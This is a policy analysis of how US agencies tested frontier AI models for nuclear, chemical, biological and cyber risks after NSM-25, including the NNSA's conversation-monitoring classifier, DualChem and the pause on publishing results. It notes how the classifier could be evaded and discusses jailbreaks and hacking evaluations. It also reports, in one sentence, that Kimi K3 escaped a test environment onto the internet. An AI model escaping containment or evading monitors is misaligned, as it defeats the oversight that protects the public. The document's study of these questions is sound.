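The Department of Energy's *AI* page states more broadly that the department, through the NNSA, leads "safety testing and systematic evaluations of frontier AI models" for nuclear and radiological risk. The page has no date and names no model or company, so it is better evidence of who has the job than of how much testing the NNSA has done. The NNSA listed slow evaluation of models as a problem in its application to the Technology Modernization Fund, which suggests that it was not delivering the rapid tests Biden had asked for.

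The capability tasking therefore counts as partly carried out. The NNSA clearly made an honest attempt, but Biden set firm requirements for what it had to include, and public evidence covers only about half of them.

The evaluation tasking counts as carried out, because two parties confirm that the NNSA tested a frontier model for nuclear risks. The testing began about a year before the deadline. Neither Anthropic nor the NNSA has published when any model arrived, so outsiders cannot check whether the testing met the 30-day limit. It is also unclear whether the NNSA fine-tuned the models, although Biden required that only "as appropriate". Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025) describes the partnership as a search for ways to deploy Claude safely in top secret environments. Smith's and Anthropic's descriptions make it unlikely that this was the only purpose.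 If it had been, the work would have been closer to an agency trying out a product, which falls outside section 3.3.

### A classifier for nuclear conversations

The partnership's one public product is a classifier that monitors Claude users' conversations. Anthropic built it with the NNSA and the national laboratories and announced it on 21 August 2025. It is meant to flag conversations about developing nuclear weapons, but not questions about reactors, nuclear medicine or arms control.

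The NNSA could not share secrets with Anthropic, and Anthropic did not want to share its users' conversations. The NNSA therefore used what it had learned from red-teaming to write a list of warning signs that it could share with Anthropic's staff. Anthropic used the list to build a classifier and tested the classifier on artificial prompts generated from examples the NNSA had supplied. The NNSA checked whether the classifier's scores matched the correct labels, Anthropic made changes, and they repeated the process.

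FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk* describes a test of the classifier on more than 300 artificial prompts. The classifier caught 94.8% of the harmful prompts, flagged none of the benign ones and labelled 96.2% of all prompts correctly.

These figures imply that about 73% of the test prompts were harmful. The classifier's only errors were harmful prompts that it missed, so those misses made up both 3.8% of all prompts and 5.2% of the harmful ones, and 3.8 ÷ 5.2 is about 0.73. With 300 prompts, that would be roughly 220 harmful ones, of which the classifier missed about 11, and 80 benign ones.

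Eighty benign prompts are too few to establish that false alarms are rare. A classifier that wrongly flags 1% of benign prompts would still have about a 45% chance (0.99^80) of flagging none of the 80.

The classifier's false-positive rate matters because almost nobody who talks to Claude is trying to build a bomb. Suppose 10 in 100,000 conversations are concerning. At the tested detection rate, the classifier would catch 9 or 10 of them. If it also flagged 1% of the rest, it would raise about 1,000 false alarms, or about 100 for each real case.

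Anthropic found false alarms when it ran the classifier on a share of real conversations. News from the Middle East had prompted people to ask about nuclear weapons, and the classifier flagged some of these conversations. A second system, which summarises several flagged conversations together, correctly identified them as harmless. The two systems together therefore work better than the classifier alone, but Anthropic has not published error rates for real conversations.

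The classifier also caught some of Anthropic's own red-teamers, who were sending deliberately alarming prompts and did not know it was running. This is stronger evidence than the artificial test, in which the prompts and the classifier were both based on the NNSA's guidance. It does not show whether the classifier would catch a spy who knows about such systems and spreads innocent-looking questions over several weeks.

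The classifier does not measure how much a model knows, so it does not itself count towards the evaluations the memorandum required. It is closer to the corrective action that was supposed to follow an evaluation. It works only where a company can monitor conversations, so it cannot cover open-weight models running on other people's computers.

Anthropic offered to share its approach with other developers through the Frontier Model Forum, but its announcement does not name any that had adopted it. Other companies may have their own arrangements with the NNSA. The NNSA could also evaluate other developers' models by joining the institute's tests, as the 2026 agreements allow.

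### The dispute with Anthropic and the Genesis Mission

Most of the public evidence about the NNSA's tests concerns Anthropic. In February 2026, during the dispute over the company's restrictions on military use, Trump ordered agencies to phase out its technology within six months. *Trump, Anthropic feud has potential implications for NNSA* (Salem, 2026) quotes an NNSA spokesperson as saying that the Energy Department was reviewing "all existing contracts and uses of Anthropic technology". The review's result is not public.

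Much of what the department stood to lose was ordinary use of Claude. Anthropic's *Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory expands Claude for Enterprise to empower scientists* describes making Claude available to about 10,000 people at the laboratory, and Axios' *These federal agencies may have a Claude problem now* (2026) also lists Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory. An agency can stop using a product and still test it for dangers to the public. The institute and the NSA both kept working with Anthropic that spring. The NNSA could have continued too, but there is no public confirmation that it did.

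The Genesis Mission, the Energy Department's programme for using AI in science, does not appear to have taken over the testing. Its results are in other areas. In June 2026, for example, the NNSA (2026) announced Aires Tide, a flight test vehicle it had developed quickly and cheaply with AI and 3D printing. Anthropic's *Genesis Mission partnership* describes ways to help scientists work faster, such as giving Claude access to fifty years of the department's research, and lists the nuclear classifier among past projects. The NNSA may still be testing models outside the programme, since its counterterrorism staff were doing so before either NSM-25 or the Genesis Mission existed.

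### The assessment for the President

The Energy Department also had to send the President an assessment, through the national security adviser, by 21 July 2025 and at least once a year after that. *Biden Sets Priorities for Applications of AI to National Security* (McKenzie, 2024) described the assessment as covering models that could make it easier to assemble or test nuclear weapons. Biden also required the department to summarise every nuclear and radiological evaluation from the previous 12 months, recommend any corrective action and judge whether its testing methods were good enough.

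The corrective action could include steps to stop a model from revealing restricted data. If the government went to court to enforce those steps, a judge would first have to decide how a law written for people and documents applies to a model that might reveal such data if asked the right question.

By July 2025 the department had work to report, since the pilot with Anthropic had run for most of the preceding year and the classifier was a month from release. But neither Anthropic's account of the partnership nor the public parts of the NNSA's laboratory reviews mention an assessment for the President, and there is no public evidence of whether the department produced one. Trump rescinded the memorandum before the second assessment was due.

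The findings would probably have to stay secret, since a list of what a model got right about nuclear weapons would help anyone trying to build one. The department could still have announced that it had delivered the assessment, or published its opinion of its own methods, without revealing anything about nuclear weapons.

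## Classified tests for chemical and biological threats

When Biden signed the memorandum, the NNSA was already testing Claude for nuclear risks, and federal law had long defined which nuclear information was secret. No comparable law covered chemical and biological threats, and no classified tests for them were publicly known. In subsection 3.3(g)(i), Biden asked for a roadmap to such tests by 22 May 2025 and a pilot project by 21 July, but set no date for testing an actual model.

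The institute led the unclassified tests in both fields, and its first two published ones covered laboratory biology but almost no chemistry.

### What the roadmap and the pilot had to include

The Energy Department, Homeland Security and the institute had to write the roadmap together and share it with the national security adviser. The White House told them to consider four subjects:

- the scope, scale and priority of the tests
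- safeguards to stop anyone from mistaking the tests for work on offensive weapons
- safeguards for sensitive and classified information
- how to keep the testing methods going over time

The last item matters because tests of this kind go out of date quickly. In *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI*, Ellison, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied biology tests using item response theory, the method behind the institute's combined scores for DeepSeek. They found that many of the tasks no longer provide useful information about models, although some harder ones do. If the agencies had written a set of questions in 2025 and never replaced any, much of it might have been useless a year later.

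The Energy Department was responsible for the pilot project. It had to provide staff, equipment and facilities "capable of conducting classified tests", but it did not have to run any. The pilot was due 60 days after the roadmap, which is little time to prepare a secure facility, so the department would probably have had to start before the roadmap was finished.

The memorandum did not clearly require permanent classified testing for chemical and biological threats either. Subsection 3.3(c) orders "enduring capabilities" for classified testing from the agencies named in 3.3(f), which covers cyber, nuclear and radiological risks, while the chemical and biological tasks are in 3.3(g). On a strict reading, the Energy Department could have run its pilot for a year and then closed it.

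The Departments of Energy and Commerce had already divided some of this work in the Department of Energy's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2024), which their officials signed in July and August 2024, two months before NSM-25. Energy would lead all testing for nuclear threats. For chemical and biological threats, Commerce would lead the unclassified tests, and Energy would "perform" both unclassified and classified ones. Neither the agreement nor NSM-25 names a leader for these classified tests.

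Commerce would also negotiate with companies on behalf of both departments for access to their models. In return, Energy would brief appropriately cleared Commerce staff on classified results. The agreement runs for five years but is not legally binding and provides no money. Either department can leave with 30 days' notice.

### Why Biden asked for a plan first

Biden ordered the NSA and the Energy Department to start building their cyber and nuclear tests immediately, but for chemical and biological tests he asked for a roadmap and did not explain why. One reason may be that a realistic test can look like weapons development, as the roadmap's second subject suggests.

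This is less of a problem for the other two agencies. The NSA openly has the job of hacking foreign networks, and the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises the United States as a nuclear-weapon state. But the United States has joined the Biological Weapons Convention and the Chemical Weapons Convention, which ban countries from developing or possessing those weapons. Both treaties allow defensive research, so whether a project is legal can depend on its purpose.

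A foreign government could mistake a classified safety test for weapons research. It might learn that scientists at an American weapons laboratory are asking an AI model to plan a biological attack and scoring the most useful answers highest. The scientists may only want to know whether the model is safe to release, but an outsider who sees part of a secret project has little evidence of its purpose, and a hostile government has an incentive to assume the worst.

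The US government has secretly studied biological threats before. In 2001 the New York Times revealed that the Pentagon had secretly built a small germ factory from commercially available equipment to learn whether terrorists could do the same. The factory made only harmless microbes, but arms control experts disagreed about whether the Biological Weapons Convention allowed secret projects of this kind.

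Realistic laboratory tests are also dangerous, so the institute's draft guidance suggests harmless stand-ins. Written tests carry a risk too, because an attacker could use a list of questions with correct answers or a record of a model's best replies.

The Energy Department's Los Alamos National Laboratory had already announced a plan with OpenAI in July 2024 to measure how much ChatGPT-4o helped experts carry out standard laboratory tasks that were safe stand-ins for dangerous ones. Earlier experiments had tested people only on written tasks. But someone still has to judge how much success at the safe tasks reveals about the dangerous ones.

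The agencies also had to agree on what to keep secret, since no law settled it and much of what an attacker would need to know is in published research. A 2024 Homeland Security report recommended "common guidance among federal agencies on classification parameters" for AI and these threats. The agencies presumably still lacked such guidance, so two departments could run a test together and then disagree about whether the answers were classified.

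These are good reasons to plan, but they don't apply equally to every test. Written questions are much easier to control than laboratory work, so the agencies could have started with those while they planned the other tests. Biden gave them 210 days to write a plan, 90 more than he gave the NSA to build a working system.

### Homeland Security's advice

Homeland Security had an ongoing duty to advise other agencies on whether a proposed test was feasible, how to interpret the results and how to reduce the risks.

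Its secret threat information would probably matter most in interpreting the results. A chemist could mark a model's answers without knowing which stages of making a weapon have usually defeated terrorist groups, but that history affects how much danger the model adds. A model that gives excellent help with one stage and poor help with another adds little if these groups have usually managed the first stage without AI but failed at the second. It may add a lot if they have usually failed at the first.

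The department's expertise on the subject was in its Countering Weapons of Mass Destruction Office. Mary Ellen Callahan, who led the office at the time, told FedScoop that its work was "all on the prevention and detection side". That made it a good adviser on tests that must not look like offensive work. The Energy Department had more to offer as a host for the tests, since it already had classified cloud systems for testing and four of the world's ten fastest supercomputers.

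Callahan's office published its main work on the subject before Biden signed NSM-25. Executive Order 14110 required a report to the President on AI and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. The office delivered it in April 2024 and the department released it in June, according to Axios' *DHS* (2024). In the report's assessment, AI could help both attackers and defenders. Defense One's *DHS details how AI could amplify biological, chemical threats* (2024) adds that laboratory access remained an obstacle for attackers, but that remote laboratory services could make it easier to work unnoticed.

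Several of its recommendations, as described in FedScoop's *DHS releases AI chemical safety recommendations, building off voluntary White House pledges*, would be useful for a classified testing programme:

- The government should write standard questions for language models and set thresholds for "unacceptably dangerous responses".
- Evaluators and red teams should receive training on specific threats if they pass background checks or get security clearances.
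- Outside testers should have a standard framework for examining models before release.

FedScoop noted that it was unclear what the first recommendation would involve. Callahan believed that the leading developers wanted to handle these risks well, but said, "They're not quite sure exactly how to do that job." Six months before Biden asked for the roadmap, Homeland Security had therefore identified much of what was missing.

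Callahan left in 2025. In *The US can't afford to dismantle DHS's Weapons of Mass Destruction Office*, published in The Hill, she warned that the office might be at risk of closure. Biden had given the advisory task to the department as a whole, so closing the office would not have ended the task, but it could have scattered the people best able to carry it out.

### Looking for the roadmap and the pilot

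The clearest public information about the classified tests dates from the five weeks after Biden signed the memorandum. The day after the signing, the Department of Energy's *DOE and NNSA Advance Historic Effort to Harness AI National Security Mission* (2024) listed coordinating assessments of chemical and biological threats among the department's new duties. It also mentioned providing "expertise, infrastructure, and facilities" for testing, the same words the memorandum uses for the pilot.

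On 30 October the Department of Energy's *DOE and Commerce Department Sign Memorandum of Understanding* (2024) announced the two departments' earlier agreement and named classified chemical and biological evaluations as a key focus. In November the institute set up its testing task force with other agencies, and the Department of Energy listed chemical and biological security among the task force's subjects.

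These announcements show that officials intended to do the work and had somewhere to coordinate it. They all came at least six months before the roadmap was due, and no public trace of the roadmap or the pilot has appeared since.

That is weak evidence that the agencies did nothing. Outsiders learned about the nuclear tests largely because Anthropic disclosed them, but three agencies could write a roadmap without involving any company. The roadmap would also probably have been at least partly classified.

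The 2024 agreement between Energy and Commerce cannot substitute for the roadmap, although earlier work can count. Homeland Security did not sign it, and it contains no testing priorities and no safeguards against mistaking a test for weapons work. The roadmap is therefore rated "no public evidence either way".

The pilot should be easier to detect, because the Department of Energy has to ask Congress for money for facilities. But the department could have avoided a separate request by using its existing classified systems, including those it used for nuclear tests, and asking a few biologists and chemists to write questions. The same conclusion therefore applies to the pilot. It also applies to Homeland Security's advice, since officials can advise on a secret test without leaving a public record.

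Classified tests of this kind may have begun by another route. Nextgov's *Commerce AI center will evaluate Google Deepmind, Microsoft and xAI models* (2026) reports that the three companies' models "will be tested in classified environments", while NIST says only that the agreements support such testing. The tests could cover chemical and biological threats, or only cyber threats.

### DualChem, a chemistry test made in the open

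The Trump administration kept the subject on the institute's agenda. The biosecurity section of its July 2025 plan, America's AI Action Plan, recommended that the institute, national security agencies and research institutions build and update evaluations of national security risks. The most detailed public result of the institute's work on chemical risks since then is DualChem, a benchmark that Scale AI released on 28 October 2026.

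Scale and the institute signed a cooperative research agreement in February 2025. According to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026), Scale asked which area of national security to start with, and the government chose chemistry. Experts from the institute and elsewhere in government helped decide the test's scope and question categories.

DualChem has 600 questions about laboratory chemistry, on subjects such as designing, making and purifying molecules. Chemists wrote the questions, and reviewers with PhD-level expertise checked them. Each question could come from an honest researcher or from someone with bad intentions. Scale keeps the questions private.

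The company tested more than 30 models. It also measured how well people with bachelor's degrees in chemistry did with and without a model's help. Sehwag (2026), in *Introducing DualChem*, gives these approximate scores:

| Who answered | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Chemistry graduates without a model | 32% |
| Chemistry graduates with a model | 48% |
| Average model alone | 50% |
| Best models alone | 67% |

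The graduates got 50% more answers right when they had help, but they still did slightly worse than the average model did alone. They may have rejected some correct answers or asked the wrong questions. The comparison is less reliable if the people and the models answered different sets of questions, but it is still a reason not to treat a model's own score as a measure of what its users can do.

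Sehwag told FedScoop that the aim was to study how much "a novice" could gain, but someone with a chemistry degree is not a novice. Beginners would have more to learn from a model but would be worse at noticing its mistakes, so they could gain more or less than the graduates' 16 percentage points.

DualChem also measures how models handle risk. The models often recognised that a question could have a harmful use and then answered it anyway. Answering is not always wrong, because a model that refused every such question would be useless to chemistry students. More worryingly, the models did not refuse more often when the risk was high and the benefit low. When Scale asked them to rate how serious the risk was, their ratings agreed only weakly with those of experts.

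The benchmark fills part of the chemistry gap in the institute's 2024 tests. It doesn't replace a classified test, because a good score on ordinary chemistry doesn't show that a model can explain how to make a weapon. It also arrived about 20 months after the agreement behind it, and more than four months after Trump rescinded NSM-25. Scale has offered to build similar tests for any other subject the government chooses, but it sells evaluations, so it has a commercial interest in the government accepting.

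Laboratory studies can give different results from written questions. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* reports a randomised trial, run between June and August 2025, in which researchers gave 153 novices a series of laboratory tasks related to virus research. One group could use language models and the other only the internet. In the group with language models, 5.2% completed the whole series, compared with 6.6% in the other group.

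Those percentages correspond to about four people in one group and five in the other, so the trial could easily have missed a moderate effect. The trial also used models from mid-2025, and later ones may help more. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that better answers lead directly to better laboratory work. To find out, the government would have to repeat such trials with newer models, using tasks safe enough not to be mistaken for weapons research.

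## How results were to reach other agencies, the President and the public

Biden divided the testing among several agencies. Under his memorandum (White House, 2024), findings were to go to the institute, the developer, the national security adviser, other agencies and the President. The memorandum did not require anyone to report them to the public or Congress.

### The route from a test to the President

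Subsection 3.3(f)(i) required every agency that conducted or funded safety tests of AI to share the results with the institute within 30 days of finishing a test. If a university team ran a test on a Defense Department grant, for example, the department would have to pass on the results. Agencies still had to protect classified information, so the NNSA could not have sent its findings about weapons design to institute staff who lacked the right clearances.

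The institute had a looser duty in return. It had to share its own findings with other agencies only "as appropriate".

The NSA's 30-day deadline for reporting to the institute could fall after a model's release. If the NSA finished testing an unreleased model on 1 March and the company released it on 15 March, the NSA would have until 31 March to tell the institute, 16 days after the public got the model. The NSA could still send the developer an urgent warning through the institute.

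The institute had a stricter duty for its own tests of at least two frontier models. It had to tell the developer and the national security adviser about any risks it found and suggest mitigations "prior to deployment". That phrase could refer to the feedback or to the mitigations, but a developer would need to know about a problem before release to fix it by then.

| Recipient | What it was to receive | When |
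|---|---|---|
| The institute | Results of other agencies' AI safety tests | Within 30 days of each test |
| The developer | Risks found in the institute's tests, and possible mitigations | Before release |
| The national security adviser | The same feedback | Before release |
| Other agencies | The institute's feedback and its report to the President | "As appropriate" |
| The President | A report from the institute, sent through the national security adviser | By 21 July 2025, then at least once a year |
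| Congress and the public | Nothing required | No date |

The report to the President had to contain three summaries:

- what the institute had learned from safety assessments of frontier models, including assessments that other agencies had shared with it
- whether the institute thought any of the problems needed mitigation, and how well the mitigations had worked
- whether the scientific tools and methods behind the assessments were good enough

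The quality of the first summary depended on the 30-day rule. If the NSA and the Energy Department had shared nothing, the President would have received little more than an account of the institute's own work. The third summary, which covered methods, might have been the most useful to a reader with no technical background. A president who learned only that o1 had done worse than biologists on most laboratory questions could have thought the model was harmless. The third summary could have explained that the testers had received an early version that often made mistakes with its tools.

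There is no public sign that the institute ever sent the report. It had plenty to write about by July 2025, and it knew about its duties under the memorandum, because NIST listed some of the institute's "multiple deliverables" in a slide presentation. If NIST said it had delivered the report, that would still need checking, because in the same slides it counted AI 800-1, guidance that never got beyond a draft, among five products it had "successfully delivered" under Executive Order 14110.

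Only one report to the President ever came due. There is no public evidence either way on whether it was submitted, because such a report could easily leave no public record.

No public document shows any agency handing over a particular result under the 30-day rule either, although the Energy Department had agreed in 2024 to brief cleared Commerce staff on its classified results. There is also no public document showing that the institute gave its feedback to the national security adviser, or that Commerce and other agencies submitted their section 6 reports to the President, which were all due on the same day in July 2025.

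### The TRAINS task force

On 20 November 2024, 27 days after Biden signed the memorandum, the institute announced the Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) Taskforce, where officials could discuss results and plan tests together. Section 3.3 does not call for a task force, but NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* presents it as a way to put the memorandum's "whole-of-government approach" into practice.

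The institute chairs the task force. Its first members were:

- the Defense Department, including the NSA and the department's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office
- the Energy Department and ten of its national laboratories
- the Department of Homeland Security, including CISA
- the National Institutes of Health, the government's main medical research agency

They were to work together to develop evaluation methods and benchmarks, assess risks and run red-teaming exercises. The subjects included nuclear, chemical, biological and cyber threats, as well as conventional military capabilities, which are not listed in section 3.3. In December 2024 the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory announced that it was one of the ten laboratories (PNNL, 2024).

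The task force then attracted little public attention until May 2026. NIST updated the old announcement on 4 May to say that TRAINS now had participants from more than 10 agencies, and the next day it announced the agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. *U.S. to Evaluate Upcoming Models* described the task force as new, although it was almost a year and a half old. The article noted that TRAINS had not disclosed which benchmarks it would use.

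It is hard to tell how much TRAINS had grown. The summary of NIST's 2024 announcement lists six agencies, or eight if CISA and the Defense Department's AI office count separately, and NIST did not name the agencies that joined later. Joining a task force also requires very little of an agency.

On paper, TRAINS met the need for coordination well. Every agency with a testing task in section 3.3 belonged to it from the start, and the institute chaired it, as Biden's plan implied. But neither version of NIST's announcement mentions a finished test, benchmark or risk assessment. The public can confirm only that the task force existed, that it had a chair and that its membership grew. The members may have done useful work in private, particularly on classified subjects.

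Some evidence suggests that TRAINS did not settle who was in charge of government testing. When Trump signed Executive Order 14409 in June 2026, some officials thought he was giving a new group work that the institute was already doing, according to people who spoke to the Wall Street Journal. That might reflect rivalry within the White House more than any failure by TRAINS. Still, if everyone had recognised the task force as the centre of government testing, it would have been the obvious group to build on.

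### The order to stop publishing

The institute chose to publish some of its results anyway. In 2024 it reported on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1. Under Trump, the institute, renamed CAISI, turned to Chinese models. It published an evaluation of DeepSeek in September 2025 and later one of Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking, which it found to be the most capable Chinese model at the time of its release but still behind the leading American ones. Its evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro followed on 1 May 2026.

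On 9 June 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that Trump administration officials had told the institute to pause its public reports on AI models (summarised in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*). The pause was to last while agencies carried out an executive order Trump had signed a week earlier. The institute would continue to test models and work with other agencies.

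Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, was one of the officials behind the instruction. The Journal described the new order as a win for him and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, and attributed the pause to growing concern that people could misuse models such as Anthropic's Mythos for cyberattacks or biological weapons.

The Journal relied on unnamed sources, and the instruction is not public. A White House spokeswoman neither confirmed nor denied the story, saying only that many agencies were contributing to Trump's AI agenda. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* describes the pause as part of a longer series of events. In May, the Commerce Department had removed a section of its website about the three new testing agreements, also without explanation.

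Senator Ted Budd, a Republican from North Carolina, objected on 26 June in a letter to Cairncross and Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser. Budd (2026) argued that open findings help other researchers and that the institute's work on DeepSeek had helped businesses avoid unsafe Chinese models. He accepted that the NSA had an important role and that adversaries might steal American technology, so he asked only that the White House let the institute publish "to the extent possible". His office's headline, *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (2026), omitted that qualifier.

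Kratsios, one of the two officials Budd wrote to, told a House hearing in July that the institute's testing was important and needed more money to attract experts, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. So he wanted the institute to do more testing, whatever he thought about publishing the results.

### What the institute published afterwards

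The pause was incomplete. On 17 July, five weeks after the Journal's story, CAISI (2026) published an assessment of GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai. GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model when it was released, and its hacking abilities were similar to those of Claude Opus 4.6. Its safeguards did not stop it from helping to develop cyberattacks, and they blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than those of the American models used for comparison.

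UK AISI and CAISI's joint *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) followed six days later. The testers had Kimi K3, Moonshot's latest model, attack a simulated company network that takes 32 steps to take over. It reached step 17 on average and completed the attack in one of ten attempts, while "the most cyber-capable U.S. models" reached 28.5 steps on average. In a second test, the models had to exploit 41 known flaws in software that powers the Chrome browser. The American models got as far as running code of their choice on 20 of the 41 on average, while Kimi K3 did not get that far on any of them.

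The text does not name those American models. In May, the institute had published separate scores for GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.6, so this looks like a compromise that let readers see how far ahead the American frontier was, but not which company's model was best at hacking. The GLM-5.2 assessment did name American models, but those in its main findings were at least five months old.

All the known evaluations published since June are of Chinese models, so it seems that either the order applied mainly to American models or officials made exceptions for foreign ones. The order may also have affected American models less than it sounds, because the institute does not appear to have published full results for an unreleased American model since o1 in December 2024.

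In an August letter to Commerce Secretary Lutnick, Representative Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee on competition with China, cited reports that the institute had stopped publishing its findings on propaganda and censorship in Chinese models (Khanna, 2026). Under Trump's AI Action Plan, the institute was supposed to publish such findings "as appropriate". Its web summary on GLM-5.2 fits Khanna's complaint, since the key findings cover abilities, safeguards and security but not censorship. Khanna also asked why officials had blocked the institute's reports, and requested an answer by 1 September.

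In November the Associated Press article carried by ABC News said the institute had stopped publishing its research. That is too broad, given the July assessments and the draft on measuring uplift that the institute released later that month. The article also dates the questions from Congress to August, although Budd had written in June. But the White House did not answer the reporter's specific questions about the institute, and there is no public sign that it has lifted the restriction. The duties NIST lists on the institute's web page include leading evaluations but not publishing the results.

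Officials have also kept the testing rules private. In August, three people familiar with the discussions told Axios that only participating companies would see the administration's new voluntary testing framework (*White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps*, 2026). The Protect Democracy Project, a nonprofit, sued the Commerce Department, the Treasury and two White House offices for the documents. The administration reached an agreement with the group in September, but Cairncross's office then declined to produce key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

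### Which results should stay secret?

The reported reason for the pause makes most sense for findings that someone could use directly. If the institute published a working jailbreak before the developer had fixed the weakness, it would give attackers a method. Test questions and a model's best replies about biological weapons also need protecting. Companies may share less with testers who might later embarrass them.

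It is much harder to justify keeping overall scores secret. Before the pause, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) had already published results for Mythos Preview, one of the models that reportedly caused the alarm. According to its *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* (2026), the model succeeded at expert-level hacking challenges 73% of the time and completed the same 32-step takeover of a company network in three of ten attempts. An American report with similar figures would have given attackers very little new information. UK AISI has since published comparable results for GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro.

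The exception for Chinese models is also hard to reconcile with the security argument. Anyone could read in the GLM-5.2 assessment that a free, downloadable model was good at hacking and would help develop attacks. That is at least as useful to criminals as a similar finding about Claude, whose users Anthropic can monitor. Officials may reasonably have decided that warning American businesses was worth the risk, but the same reasoning would justify publishing many results on American models too.

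Kimi K3 shows how publishing test results can warn users before an incident. In July, the two institutes reported that the model's safeguards had not prevented it from attempting attacks. Anyone planning to run it therefore had public notice that it needed tight controls before August, when, according to Khanna's letter, it escaped from a test environment onto the open internet.

The Associated Press compares AI testing with car safety, where government researchers crash cars, publish the data and set standards. Buyers can then choose safer cars, which gives manufacturers a reason to build them. The comparison holds for test scores but not for jailbreaks, because a published jailbreak, unlike a crash-test report, can help someone cause harm.

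Without published government results, the public has to rely on the developers. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) argues that safety claims about AI still rest entirely on tests run by companies or by testers they choose. That is too strong while the institute is testing models, but it is nearly true of the evidence outsiders can check. Publishing the government's results would also make it harder for officials to soften a finding.

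The choice therefore depends on the kind of result:

| Kind of result | Better course | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Working jailbreak or unfixed software flaw | Secret until the developer fixes it | Attackers could use it at once |
| Test questions, correct answers and dangerous replies | Secret | They could help attackers or spoil the test |
| Overall scores for a released model | Public | Customers need them, and attackers can try the model themselves |
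| Overall scores for an unreleased model | Public on release | The developer's plans are confidential until then |
| Test methods and their known weaknesses | Public, except for classified details | Outsiders can find mistakes |
| Rules for choosing and judging models | Public, except for classified thresholds | Companies and voters can check for favouritism |

The first row already has a precedent in the ChatGPT Agent flaws, which OpenAI described publicly only after fixing them.

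Biology results are the hardest to publish because even a summary can be sensitive. If testers found that a model helped beginners past a particular obstacle in making a virus, and the institute named that obstacle, would-be attackers would learn where to use the model. The institute could instead announce only that the model had given significant help and what safeguards the developer had added. Biden wanted similar information in the first two parts of the report to the President, so an unclassified version of that report could have served the public reasonably well.

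## What replaced the mandate in June 2026

Biden's testing scheme covered several dangers and gave the institute the central role, while Trump's replacement concentrates on hacking. The replacement's timing was probably due in large part to Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, which proved able in the spring of 2026 to exploit flaws in widely used software. Officials had to decide quickly who should have access to the model.

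### From Mythos to a signed order

Executive Order 14409, which Trump signed on 2 June, does not mention Mythos, but its timing and contents suggest a link to that model. The law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026) says the order came amid heightened concern about frontier models with advanced cyber capabilities. The order lets developers and the government choose early users together, and the White House had opposed Anthropic's plan to share Mythos more widely. After a dispute over access to one model, Trump in effect created a standing procedure for deciding who gets early access.

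Trump had backed away from an earlier version in May over concerns about regulation, according to Roll Call's *Executive order sets voluntary cyber reviews for advanced AI* (2026). The contents of that draft are less certain, but Tech Jack Solutions, a small technology site, relays reports that it would have required a 90-day review before release. OpenAI and Anthropic reportedly wanted 14 days, and Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and David Sacks reportedly lobbied Trump directly. The White House has not confirmed the lobbying or the 14-day request. The signed order is at least consistent with these reports, because it allows up to 30 days and disclaims any licensing.

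### What Executive Order 14409 set up

Much of the order is about defending computer networks. Trump gave agencies 30 days to prioritise the cyber defence of government systems and to form a clearinghouse under the Treasury. There, AI companies and infrastructure operators could coordinate how they search for software flaws and distribute patches. Insurance Journal's *US to Launch AI and Cybersecurity Coordination Group, White House Says* (2026) reported in mid-July that the group included developers of open-source models, though officials did not name them.

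Section 3 partly overlaps with section 3.3 of Biden's memorandum. Trump gave the Treasury, the NSA and CISA until 1 August to complete two tasks, according to the text published by the White House.

The first was a classified benchmarking process for advanced cyber capabilities, with a threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The NSA's director makes that determination after consulting the national cyber director, the president's science adviser and CISA's director. "Determination" could mean setting the threshold or judging a particular model against it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) interprets it as both.

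The second was a voluntary framework under which a developer could:

- ask the government whether a model under development is covered
- give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners"
- work with the government to choose which partners get early access

The order does not define a trusted partner. The Congressional Research Service gives critical infrastructure companies as an example.

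The 30-day period comes before the release to those partners, which may be well before the public release. Suppose a company plans to give a model to a group of banks on 1 October and to everyone else on 1 November. The government could start testing on 1 September, 61 days before the public got the model. But 30 days is a maximum, so a company that offered three days would also be within the order's terms. The government does not have to finish its tests in that time, and the company does not have to wait for the results.

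Trump also stated that nothing in section 3 authorises a mandatory "licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. This statement limits only section 3, so the government keeps its other powers, including the export controls that it used against Anthropic about a week later.

The Commerce Department has a minor role. The three lead agencies had to consult it, through NIST's director, when they designed the benchmark and the framework, but NIST is not among those the NSA's director must consult about covered models. The order does not mention the institute, despite its testing agreements with five developers.

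### NSPM-11 and the end of NSM-25

Three days later, on 5 June, Trump signed National Security Presidential Memorandum 11 (NSPM-11), which is mainly about how the armed forces and intelligence agencies should buy and use AI. Section 3(f) of the text published by the White House "rescinds and replaces National Security Memorandum-25 and associated guidance", and the memorandum does not name the institute.

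"Associated guidance" presumably means the framework on agencies' use of AI that the Biden administration published alongside NSM-25. The phrase could also cover AI 800-1, the institute's draft guidance for developers, which cites NSM-25. The draft also cites the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020, which should be enough of a legal basis for the institute to finish it.

Other parts of the testing system did not depend on NSM-25. The institute's agreements with companies rest on NIST's own legal powers. The Energy and Commerce departments signed their five-year testing agreement before Biden issued the memorandum, so the rescission did not end it.

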